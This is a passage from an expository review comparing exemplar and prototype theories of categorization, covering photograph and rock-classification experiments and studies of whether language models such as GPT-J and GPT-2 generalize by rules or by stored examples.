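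People chose the official label 95 percent of the time, and they were unanimous on about a third of the photographs. The photographs they disagreed on are more useful for comparing theories, because a model has to predict how many people will choose dog and how many will choose cat. The most common confusions were between cats and dogs, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks.

Both kinds of model need a feature space, and Battleday and colleagues tried five. One was the raw pixels, and another used a hand-made formula that describes the directions of edges in each part of the picture. The other three came from neural networks. One network was trained without category labels to generate images. The other two, AlexNet and DenseNet, were trained to classify 50,000 other photographs from the same ten categories, and they labelled 82 and 93 percent of the test photographs correctly. For these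 two, the features were the numbers the network computes just before it outputs a label.

The models used similarity and response scaling much as the GCM does. The simplest prototype model weighted every feature equally. A "linear" version learned one weight per feature, and a "quadratic" version learned a separate weight for each feature in each category, so a feature could matter for frogs but not for trucks. The exemplar model compared each photograph with 1,000 members of every category and could also learn one weight per feature. The researchers fitted the weights to some of the judgments and used the others to guard against overfitting.

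The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from AlexNet and DenseNet features, and poorly from the other three sets. The two successful sets came from the networks trained on labelled photographs. The number of features does not explain the difference, since the edge descriptions had about as many as DenseNet.

Within each feature set, the linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, and penalizing extra parameters changed this little. With DenseNet features, the quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model predicted people's choices better than the network's own output did, mainly on photographs that people disagreed about. An earlier version of the study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), concluded that prototypes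 outperform exemplars, but the published version claims only that the two can perform comparably.

### Why extra dimensions help prototypes

Exemplar models had usually outperformed prototype models in the laboratory, where items vary on only a few dimensions. The Type II problem shows why the number of dimensions could matter. Category A contains black squares and white triangles, and category B contains white squares and black triangles. Plotted by shape and colour, these four clusters lie at the corners of a square, with each category's two clusters diagonally opposite each other. Both categories therefore have the same average, at the centre of the square, so a prototype model can only guess. An exemplar model can still classify the clusters correctly.

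With a third dimension, the four clusters can be equally far apart, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. If every edge is 1 unit long, each of A's clusters is 0.5 units from A's average and 0.87 units from B's. The prototype model now classifies every cluster correctly, although each category still has two separate clusters. With hundreds of dimensions, clusters placed at random tend to be about equally far apart, for the same reason that random distortions of a dot pattern are. The arrangement that makes a prototype model fail in two dimensions is therefore unlikely to arise by chance in hundreds of dimensions.

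Battleday and colleagues used simulated categories to test how the number of dimensions affects the accuracy of exemplar and prototype models. The simplest categories had one cluster each, and the most complex had two clusters paired at random. They varied the number of dimensions and training items, and averaged the results over 300 sets of categories for each combination. When complex categories had few dimensions, the exemplar model's lead grew with the number of training items. When they had many dimensions and many training items, the two models were equally accurate. Most laboratory studies that favour exemplars resemble the first case. Photographs resemble the second, since current methods need roughly 64 to 1,024 features to classify them well.

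This explains how a prototype model can succeed with photographs, but it also makes the tie between the two models weaker evidence about how people categorize. If the models classify nearly everything alike, people's answers will fit both, whichever method people use.

AlexNet and DenseNet features give prototypes a second advantage. To choose a label, each network computes a learned weighted sum of its final features for each category and picks the category with the highest total. This procedure can separate categories only with flat boundaries, so training changes the features until flat boundaries work. The simpler prototype models also draw flat boundaries, so the networks had already arranged the photographs in a way that suits these models. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that prototypes also matched exemplars on pixels and edge descriptions, which nobody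 had designed for flat boundaries. However, neither model predicted people well from those features, so that tie is weak evidence about how people categorize.

### Ten kinds of rock

Rock types are natural categories with typical and atypical members and fuzzy boundaries, but most people know little about them, so experimenters have more control over which examples people learn from. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel (2017) found that a simple exemplar model predicted how accurately people classified different rock types and which types they confused. However, most early rock experiments used only three training examples per category and tested people immediately.

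In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) designed an experiment that should have favoured prototypes. People learned ten types of igneous rock, including granite, basalt and pumice, from nine examples of each type. They took a test straight after training and another a week later, because early dot-pattern studies had suggested that prototypes outlast memories of single items. The analysis included the 58 people who completed both tests.

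During training, people saw each of the 90 rocks six times and were told the right answer after every response. Each test contained those 90 rocks, 30 new rocks and 30 altered copies of trained rocks. The researchers made each copy by rotating the picture, making the rock slightly lighter or darker, and trimming its edge to change its outline. Similarity ratings confirmed that the copies closely resembled the originals but that people could clearly tell them apart.

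People's judgments of how similar the rocks looked yielded eight dimensions of the feature space, including lightness, grain size, roughness and shininess. Nosofsky and colleagues added five features that other people had rated directly, such as holes and the curved, shell-like surfaces left when some rocks break. Earlier experiments had shown that people also used these features to tell rock types apart.

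In both tests, people were most accurate on the trained rocks, less accurate on the altered copies and least accurate on the other new rocks. The three groups of rocks were about equally far from their category averages, so a pure prototype model predicts no such differences.

### Altered copies and rote memory

The advantage for trained rocks could come from recall alone, as Smith and Minda had argued about the nine-card experiment. Nosofsky and colleagues tested a model that combines prototypes with recall:

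probability correct = *m* + (1 − *m*) · (probability correct from the prototypes)

Here *m* is the probability that the person recalls the label of that particular rock. For new rocks, including the altered copies, *m* is zero, so the model predicts that the copies will be no easier to classify than other new rocks at the same distance from the prototype. An exemplar model predicts that they will be easier, because each one closely resembles a stored rock.

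Suppose a category has nine stored members, *c* is 2 and γ is 1. An ordinary new rock is 1.41 units from all nine members. An altered copy is 0.3 units from its original and 1.41 from the other eight, and a trained rock matches itself exactly. If each rock's summed similarity to the other categories is 0.6, the exemplar model gives the probabilities in the last row of this table. The first two rows assume that the prototypes alone give the right answer 47 percent of the time and that *m* is 0.45.

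| Model | Trained rock | Altered copy | Other new rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Exemplar | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The second and third models make the same predictions for trained rocks and ordinary new rocks, but different predictions for the altered copies. People did better on the copies than on the other new rocks, so they were using memories of particular rocks to generalize to rocks they had not seen before.

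The pattern did not appear for basalt and diorite, where people did no better on the copies than on the other new rocks. The models partly predict these exceptions. The researchers had chosen the originals at random, and the ones in these two categories seem to have been hard to classify, perhaps because they resembled other types of rock.

Rote memory could explain some of the copies' advantage in the ten-category experiment if people sometimes mistook a copy for its original and gave the original's label. In a later recognition experiment, reported in *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, Nosofsky and Meagher (2022) trained people on 180 rocks from three broad classes, then asked them whether each of 540 rocks was old or new. The 82 people in the analysis called the originals old 57 percent of the time, the altered copies 41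 percent and the other new rocks 36 percent. People were therefore only slightly more likely to mistake a copy for an old rock than they were to mistake another new rock for one. If the same was true in the ten-category experiment, mistaken identity could explain only a small advantage for the copies.

The recognition results also favoured exemplars over summaries. A prototype model predicted that people would call the rocks in every group old about 43 percent of the time. Anderson's rational model, which can store several averages per category, predicted almost no difference between originals (45 percent) and copies (44 percent). The exemplar model predicted 56 percent for originals, 45 percent for copies and 36 percent for other new rocks.

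But the exemplar model could not explain why people recognized some trained rocks much more readily than others. Every trained rock matches its own memory perfectly, so the model gave them all nearly the same probability of being recognized. When Nosofsky and Meagher added ratings of how distinctive each rock's features were, the model explained 59 percent of the variance, up from 49 percent. Similarity in a shared feature space therefore does not fully account for how memorable a rock is.

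### How much better the exemplar model fitted

Nosofsky and colleagues also fitted the three models to how often people put each of the 150 rocks in each of the ten categories. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how poorly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. A lower value is better, but values can be compared only within the same test.

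| Model | Parameters | Immediate test | Test after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar (GCM) | 7 | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype | 6 | 45,304 | 49,461 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 7 | 41,090 | 47,350 |

The exemplar model fit the data better both times, but adding rote memory to the prototype model removed about four-fifths of the gap, both in the immediate test and a week later. Recall could therefore also explain most of the exemplar model's lead over a pure prototype model. The remaining difference, 1,138 BIC points in the immediate test, is still very large by the usual standards, and the results for the altered copies show where some of it comes from.

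After a week, the exemplar model still did better than the prototype model, contrary to what the older dot-pattern studies would suggest, although the gap fell by about half. Nosofsky and colleagues modelled forgetting mainly as a drop in sensitivity, which would narrow the gap. They note that a fuller account would also include people losing some exemplars or forgetting their labels.

The exemplar model's one consistent failure was that it underestimated how accurately people classified ordinary new rocks. This might mean that people had also learned something about each category as a whole. Nosofsky and colleagues tried a model that generalizes from both exemplars and prototypes, but it fitted only slightly better and still underestimated accuracy on these rocks. They think it more likely that people noticed features that rocks of the same type share but that the feature space leaves out.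 An earlier rock study, *Model guided search for optimal natural science category training*, similarly suggested that the space represents rocks of the same type as less alike than they look to people. This is plausible, since people had already turned out to use features missing from the original eight dimensions. But almost any failure of a similarity model could be blamed on a missing feature, so the explanation remains weak until someone finds and measures that feature.

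The extended journal version, *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2022), again reports a far better fit for the exemplar model. It also concludes that people generalized to new rocks from the ones they remembered, rather than relying on all-or-none rote memories.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nosofsky and colleagues raised three objections to the 2019 version of the photograph study. One was that the prototype models that fitted well had ten times as many free parameters in their distance measure as the exemplar model. This is true of the quadratic version, which learns separate weights for each of the ten categories. With 300 features, it would have 3,000 weights, compared with 300 for the exemplar model. Battleday and colleagues had partly guarded against the advantage of extra parameters by cross-validating and penalizing them. Their linear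 prototype model also did about as well as the exemplar model overall, with roughly the same number of weights.

A second objection is that participants had been seeing cats and trucks all their lives, and nobody can list the ones they remember, so the exemplar model had to use photographs from the data set as substitutes. This probably handicaps an exemplar model more than a prototype model. Two large samples of cats can have nearly the same average even if no cat appears in both, but an exemplar model can account for the effect of a participant's memory of an unusual cat only if it has stored a similar one. In the rock experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew all 90 training examples.

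Nosofsky and colleagues also questioned whether features from the last stage of an image classifier are the basic features that people use to categorize. A network trained on pictures of cats may compute roughly how catlike a picture is. Almost any model will classify well with a feature like that, because the network has already done most of the categorizing.

The rock study used nine examples per category, which is a lot for a laboratory experiment but very few compared with the number of dogs an adult has seen. Nosofsky and colleagues accept that larger categories or longer delays might still produce evidence of prototypes, and that models with several averages per category might fit the rocks better. The rock space also has only 13 dimensions, far fewer than the feature sets that worked for photographs, so the predictions of the exemplar and prototype models can differ more. Both studies'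 conclusions could therefore be correct for their own materials. New learners may depend on the few rocks they remember, while people who have known cats for decades may have a feature space in which either model can easily separate cats from dogs.

### Learning features and categories together

In the photograph study, none of the models learned the features it used. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, let each kind of model learn its own. They replaced the usual final layer of neural networks with points, called centres, in each network's feature space, and trained the networks on the CIFAR-10 training photographs. A network classifies a photograph by how close it is to each category's centres. Training adjusts the centres and the features together. A model with one centre per category is a prototype model,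 and a model with 5,000 per category, one for each training photograph, is an exemplar model. Models with numbers in between are mixtures of the two.

The networks learned only from the correct labels. Singh and colleagues then compared the networks' probabilities with people's choices in CIFAR-10H. For a picture that 60 percent of people called a dog and 40 percent called a cat, a network did well if it gave similar probabilities. The table shows averages over ten training runs for one network design, using the simplest version of the prototype model.

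| Final layer | Correct labels, percent | Error in predicting people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 0.78 |
| Prototype, one centre per category | 92.3 | 0.55 |
| Mixture, several centres per category | 92.5 | 0.45 |
| Exemplar, 5,000 centres per category | 92.1 | 0.57 |

All four versions were almost equally accurate, but some matched people's uncertainty much better than others. Across 90 trained networks of this design, accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well the networks matched people. The past-tense networks, similarly, could get the right answer without behaving like people.

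About ten centres per category matched people best, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. This favours a middle position between the two theories, like the models with several averages that did well on the nine-card experiment. With a second network design, however, the prototype, mixture and exemplar versions nearly tied, with errors of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.74.

The exemplar version is also not quite an exemplar model, because its centres need not match any photograph by the end of training. Each centre starts at the position of a training photograph in the untrained network, but training then moves it wherever that improves classification. The comparison therefore tests how many reference points a category needs, not whether people store memories of individual cats.

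Prototypes can also influence the features a network learns before it receives any labels. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) trained networks to compress and reconstruct images without labels. Some of the networks were built on the assumption that images cluster around prototypes, which the networks had to learn. These networks separated the ten handwritten digits much more clearly than a standard network did, and their features also formed tighter clusters on CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that such features can improve later categorization, depending on how complicated the category boundaries are. A learner could therefore use prototypes to build its features and then classify new items by comparing them with stored examples in the resulting space.

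### Similarity judgments from newer models

General-purpose AI models are another source of features. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Nosofsky, tested several models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, on 360 rock pictures. The models rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, as the earlier studies had done with human ratings.

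The resulting dimensions were close to the human ones. For GPT-4o, the correlations were about 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red–green hue. The correlation for hue rose to 0.80 when GPT-4o's space was allowed ten dimensions before being matched to the human space, so its ratings did contain information about colour.

Sanders and colleagues then used these spaces in the GCM to predict how people had classified 120 igneous rocks into ten types. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 led to substantially better predictions than the space from human ratings. One likely reason is that most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings, so the human space was noisy. But GPT-4o may also recognize granite and therefore rate two pieces of it as more alike. Its ratings would then contain some of the category information that Nosofsky and colleagues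 objected to in the photograph study. The test used only an exemplar model, so it shows that better features improve that model's predictions but does not compare it with a prototype model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison with a text-only model, LLaMA3-70B, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave the model a few dozen worked examples, had it supply the words that matched descriptions of everyday objects, and recorded its internal features just before it produced each word. They then used these features to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food, leaving out one object at a time. Assigning the left-out object to the category with the nearest average was correct 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for assigning it to the category of its nearest neighbour.

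The prototype method was therefore slightly more accurate, but the exemplar method was an extreme version that relied on a single neighbour, like the GCM at very high sensitivity, so one oddly placed object could cause an error. Adding up the similarity to many objects would reduce that risk and might close the gap. Xu and colleagues also scored both methods against fixed category labels rather than people's own choices and errors, so the result shows only that averages sort these objects well in the language model's feature space.

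## Rules or stored words in language models

A rule for the English past tense predicts "ricked" for the invented verb "rick", and so does comparison with stored regular verbs, so a network that produces "ricked" could be using either. English is less consistent about turning adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* ("availability") and those in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"), but some adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* take *-ity* and others take *-ness*. For a new adjective in *-ive* or *-ous*, a rule and a set of similar stored words can therefore predict different nouns.

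In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used these nouns to study GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. They chose GPT-J because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. This let them count how often each noun appeared in the text, train two psychological models on the same nouns, and see which model's answers were closer to GPT-J's.

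### Two hundred invented adjectives

The two models were Albright and Hayes's rule learner and the GCM. Hofmann and colleagues trained both on the Pile's adjective–noun pairs for the four endings, about 24,000 nouns. They trained each model on types, counting every noun once, and separately on tokens, counting every occurrence.

Hofmann and colleagues then invented 50 adjectives for each ending, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile, so GPT-J could not have recalled the answers. For each adjective, they counted whichever noun GPT-J gave the higher probability as its choice, and they repeated this with 12 prompts. The table shows the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each model matched.

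| Ending | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

Both models always predicted *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so they perform equally well on these regular endings. They made the same prediction for only 54 percent of the adjectives with the other two endings, where the token-based GCM matched GPT-J best.

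The models can predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule learner predicts "pepulativity" because its rule adding *-ity* after *-tive* has the highest confidence of all the rules that apply. The GCM adds up the support from similar adjectives. With types it also predicts *-ity*, and among nouns from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But one of the closest adjectives is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. These two nouns carry equal weight as types, but their token counts favour *-ness* by 59 to 1. Close neighbours like this one lead the token-based GCM to predict "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

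The token-based GCM's overall lead over the best rule learner was small, at about one adjective out of 50 for *-ive* and two out of 50 for *-ous*, and only the *-ous* lead was statistically significant. The type-based GCM did worse than both rule learners on both endings. Storing words is therefore not enough to make a model resemble GPT-J, because how the model counts them also matters.

Even the best model failed to match about 30 percent of GPT-J's choices on the variable endings. Some of these mismatches are probably noise, because GPT-J's answers depended partly on the prompt, while the GCM gives one answer per adjective. Others may come from a process that neither model describes. For example, the rule learner applies only its most reliable rule. A learner that combined the predictions of many narrow rules would be influenced by small groups of similar words, much as the GCM is. The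 results therefore count against this rule learner more than against rules in general. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to the usual choice of alternatives, arguing that tests of language models too often equate generalization with algebraic rules operating on words. It proposes instead that language combines constructions of many sizes and degrees of abstraction.

### Whether regular endings need a rule

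The tie on *-able* and *-ish* is compatible with a two-route account like Pinker and Prince's, in which GPT-J applies a rule to regular endings and relies on similar words only for the variable ones. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real adjectives from ten classes, using only adjectives for which just one of the two possible nouns appeared in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that appeared there and the one that did not. They then compared confidence for nouns that occurred at most ten times with confidence for nouns that occurred more than 100 times.

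If a rule produces a regular noun anew each time, the noun's frequency should not affect the model's confidence in it. But GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns for every ending and every prompt, even for regular endings such as *-less* and *-ish*. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of these endings.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The test does show that GPT-J retains information about individual regular nouns, which is memorization. GPT-J also chose the more frequent noun for 89.5 percent of the 48,995 adjectives in the Pile, and for 84.2 percent of those in *-ive*, where the ending alone is a poor guide. But all of these words were in its training data. A model could store "selfishness" and still use a rule for "friquish", and Hofmann and colleagues mention that language models may memorize examples but generalize only by rules.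 For new adjectives in *-ish*, the GCM and the rule learner make the same predictions.

Another result fits analogy better. Frequency raised GPT-J's confidence most for the endings whose nouns are most divided between *-ity* and *-ness*, and the degree of division accounted for 75 percent of the variance in the increase. An exemplar model predicts this, because when all of a word's neighbours agree, its own frequency adds little. However, Hofmann and colleagues expressed each increase as a percentage of GPT-J's confidence in rare nouns, which was already higher for regular endings. A rise from 2 to 3 is 50 percent, but a rise from 5 to 6 is 20 percent, so some of the pattern would appear even if frequency added the same amount for every ending.

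### Counting words or counting occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose a noun for each invented adjective. The table shows the percentage of the time each model agreed with the majority. It includes GPT-4, a later and more capable model.

| Ending | Rule learner, types | GCM, types | GCM, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96 |
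| *-ish* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| *-ive* | 72 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| *-ous* | 56 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

The type-based GCM matched people best, but on only two more adjectives than the type-based rule learner for *-ive* and four more for *-ous*. On both variable endings, each psychological model matched people more often when it counted types rather than tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that type frequency guides how people generalize. People apparently treat "manipulativeness" as one example of *-ness* even after hearing it many times, whereas GPT-J behaves as though it were many examples.

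GPT-4 agreed with people even less often than GPT-J did, but the two models are hard to compare because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's probabilities and instead asked it directly which noun it preferred. On 50 adjectives, scores of 40 and 44 percent are also not clearly different from guessing. The participants came from a university community, while much of the Pile is informal web text, so the participants may have known a somewhat different set of nouns from those in the Pile.

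Hofmann and colleagues found the same contrast in how familiar rare words seem. People tend to find a word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognize its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people rated the 1,005 with recognizable parts as more familiar than the rest. GPT-J gave those 1,005 words slightly lower probabilities than the rest, in line with their slightly lower frequency. Probability is only a stand-in for familiarity, but GPT-J showed no sign of the advantage people get from known parts.

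It would be too strong to conclude that language models count only tokens. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, trained GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on an artificial language in which each string consists of a context word, then X or Y, then A or B. Each context word has its own rate of A, but the words that precede X have similar rates, and so do the words that precede Y. To predict the rate of A after a rare context word, a statistician would combine two sources of evidence:

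estimate = *w* · (rate after this word) + (1 − *w*) · (rate in its group)

The weight *w* grows with the number of times the word has occurred. Similarly, GPT-2 relied more on the group when the context word was rare. It also relied more on a group of 100 different words than on a group of ten, even when both groups occurred equally often overall. The number of different words in a group, or its type frequency, had a weaker effect on GPT-2 than on the statistical model Kapatsinski used for comparison, so GPT-2 may underuse it.

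### A single property in newer models

Some accounts of the GPT-J study draw conclusions about much more than nouns. In Ravindran's *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* (2025), Pierrehumbert, who co-wrote the study, says of language models, "They do not use rules." The title of a University of Oxford news release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, extends the conclusion to ChatGPT.

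Research on newer models makes such a general claim hard to defend. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the choice between "a" and "an" in small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The choice depends on the next word's first sound, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Using only words whose spelling matches their sound, Kim and Lee found a direction in each model's feature space that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the others. The direction correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university" (41 of 41 in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma). When they removed this direction, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words.

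To test whether the models use this information, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial words for each model, each a random point statistically similar to the points for real words. They moved each point along the vowel direction, kept everything else about it fixed, and had the model translate a Chinese sentence containing the word into English. As the points moved towards the vowel end, the average preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models had not been trained on these words, so they could not have stored an article for them.

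This behaviour resembles a rule because one property of the word controls the choice, regardless of its other properties. Kim and Lee call it rule-like without claiming that the models contain a symbolic rule. An exemplar model like ALCOVE could behave the same way by attending only to the first sound. The choice of article is as regular as the choice of noun after *-ish*, so it does not affect the results for *-ive* and *-ous*.

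*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models: Models Coerce, but do not Preempt* (2026) used invented words to test two other abilities, making sense of unusual combinations (coercion) and avoiding combinations that speakers avoid (preemption). English speakers, for example, say "the sleeping child" but not "the asleep child", although nobody tells them not to. The models managed the unusual combinations but did not learn what to avoid. They can therefore use words they were not trained on, but without the restrictions that people learn.

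### Classes of verbs before single verbs

Training might give clearer evidence than the finished model. Researchers disagree about whether children learning language start with abstract patterns or with particular phrases that they gradually generalize. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for the same two possibilities in GPT-2 by examining 450 copies saved during its training.

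They compared 35 verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with 36 verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a place. For each verb they collected real sentences up to the words "to the" and averaged GPT-2's predictions for the next word. They measured how much the predictions for two verbs differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½ · [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

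*P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the possible next words after each verb, and *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. *D* is 0 when *P* and *Q* are identical and 0.693 when they have no words in common.

On this approach, a model begins learning about classes when verbs become significantly closer to their own class than to the other one, and about individual verbs when verbs of the same class move apart. For the giving and motion verbs, the classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. For two other classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first.

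They also checked whether the training text alone could produce this order. In a simple model that counted which words occurred with each verb, the order was reversed, and individual verbs diverged before the classes separated. They took this as evidence that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that a store of examples lacks.

### Memorizers that seem to abstract

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a store of examples can produce either order. They simulated two learners that estimate each verb's predictions only from that verb's own occurrences. What these learners learn about "give" does not affect "sell", and they have no representation of a class.

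The simpler one, the zero-sensitivity learner, starts by treating every word as equally likely after every verb and moves smoothly towards the truth:

estimate = (1 − *α*) · (equal probabilities) + *α* · (the verb's true probabilities)

Here *α* rises from 0 to 1 during learning. Suppose the only possible nouns are "public", "family", "airport" and "scene". Their true probabilities, in that order, are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after "give", 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 after "sell", and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 after "go". When *α* is 0.1, *D* is 0.0004 between "give" and "sell" and 0.0020 between "give" and "go". Both differences are tiny, but "give" is already five times as far from "go" as from "sell".

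The test for classes only compares distances with one another, so it can detect this pattern as soon as there are enough verbs. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed value, 0.01 in the simulations. "Give" and "sell" do not differ by that much until *α* reaches about 0.58. The classes therefore seem to come first because their test is easier to pass early on. This learner showed classes first in 85 percent of simulation runs, and most exceptions occurred when the classes were barely distinct.

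The other learner, the variable-sensitivity learner, counts the words it actually meets after each verb:

estimated probability of a word = (times it followed the verb + *k*) / (*n* + *k* · *V*)

*V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, which was 1,000, and *n* is the number of words observed after the verb so far. The constant *k* acts like *k* imaginary sightings of every word, so a large *k* makes the learner less sensitive to any single observation. (This is not the GCM's sensitivity *c*.)

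Suppose the learner has seen one word after "give" and a different one after "sell". If *k* is 0.01, the two verbs already differ by 0.059, well above the threshold, even though the difference may be due to chance. If *k* is 1, they differ by only 0.0002, so the learner needs many more observations to pass the test for individual verbs, and by then it may have detected the classes. The table shows the percentage of simulations that produced each order.

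| *k* | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

Jian and Manning's counting model used the same formula with *k* set to 0.5. Their vocabulary and data were different, so the transition might not occur at the same value of *k*. But they tested only one value, and a different one might have produced the order they found in GPT-2.

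Kapatsinski's experiment suggests that GPT-2 does not memorize each verb separately, and the simulations do not show that it does. After one pass through the artificial language, GPT-2 treated all context words in a group alike, and by the twentieth pass it mostly distinguished them. Evidence about one word therefore affected GPT-2's predictions for others, which is impossible in Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that such sharing could dampen the effect of single observations, as a high *k* does, without being an abstraction. An exemplar model with low sensitivity *c* also shares evidence widely, though it stores only examples.

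Jian and Manning also argued that GPT-2 learned different patterns abruptly and one after another. Before step 100, it began to learn which verbs need an object. It began to learn the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. The simulations do not cover this sequence, but Jian and Manning acknowledge that it could reflect how common each pattern is in the training text.

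Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether anyone can separate the two kinds of learning. Much of what distinguishes "give" from "go" is also true of "sell". So a network that learns how "give" behaves also learns a good deal about its class, even if it never represents the class itself.

### Compression beyond the grammar

Another approach compares strings from a network's training data with new strings that follow the same grammar. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) did this in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every string has one word from each of categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from category U at the start or the end.

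They measured how much a network had learned in bits. A string with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so the better a network predicts a string, the more it can compress it. A network that has learned nothing gives all 60 words the same chance in each of the six positions, which takes 6 · log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits. A network that has learned the whole grammar, but not which strings were in the training set, still has ten possible words in each position and two possible places for U. That takes 1 + 6 · log₂ 10, or 20.93 bits.

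Knowing the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits on an average string. If a network saves more than that on its training strings, it must have learned which particular combinations were in the training set. The extra compression measures memorization, even if we don't know how the network stores the information.

The grammar allows two million strings, and the training set contained one million of them. A network that had memorized the training set perfectly could therefore give each training string twice the probability that the grammar justifies, which saves only one more bit per string. The number of extra bits needed to encode a new string has no upper limit, because the network can give that string a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

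Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers. Early in training, each network's compression of familiar strings and of new combinations of familiar words improved together, approaching the 14.51-bit limit. The smallest network stayed near that limit. The two larger ones went on to compress familiar strings beyond it, while their compression of new strings got worse. By the end, the largest network gave higher probabilities to almost all the familiar strings tested than to the new ones.

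The networks' improvement on new strings is better evidence of early generalization than the order in which verbs separate, because a network that stored only whole strings would not improve on new ones. Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners could produce the abstraction-first order without being able to generalize. But the networks may not have represented categories as such, since a network could also predict a new combination by comparing its words with words that had occurred in similar positions.

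In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on a language in which words from category M always precede words from category N. They tested the networks by giving them the average of the M words' representations, something close to a prototype, as though it were a word. Early in training, the networks predicted an N word after this average, although they had never been trained on it. After very long training, the largest network no longer did, though it still usually predicted an N word after real M words.

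Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to *How much do language models memorize?*, in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that language models memorize until they run out of capacity and only then begin to generalize. Morris and colleagues put that capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate GPT-J could hold about 2.7 gigabytes, which is a tiny fraction of the Pile but ample room for tens of thousands of nouns.

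The two findings may not conflict. Morris and colleagues trained models on data sets of increasing size, and memorization fell once a data set exceeded a model's capacity. Wang and colleagues kept the data the same and followed each network over time. A network with spare capacity could generalize early in training and still end up memorizing its data. Wang and colleagues' method needs a complete grammar to calculate the limit. Nobody has one for English, so they could not apply the method in this form to GPT-J.

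## Neural networks that learn a rule and its exceptions together

Wang and colleagues' larger networks learned a grammar first and then memorized particular strings, and their predictions for new strings got worse as they memorized. Image classifiers, however, can memorize on a much larger scale and still do well on photographs that weren't in their training data.

### Fitting random labels

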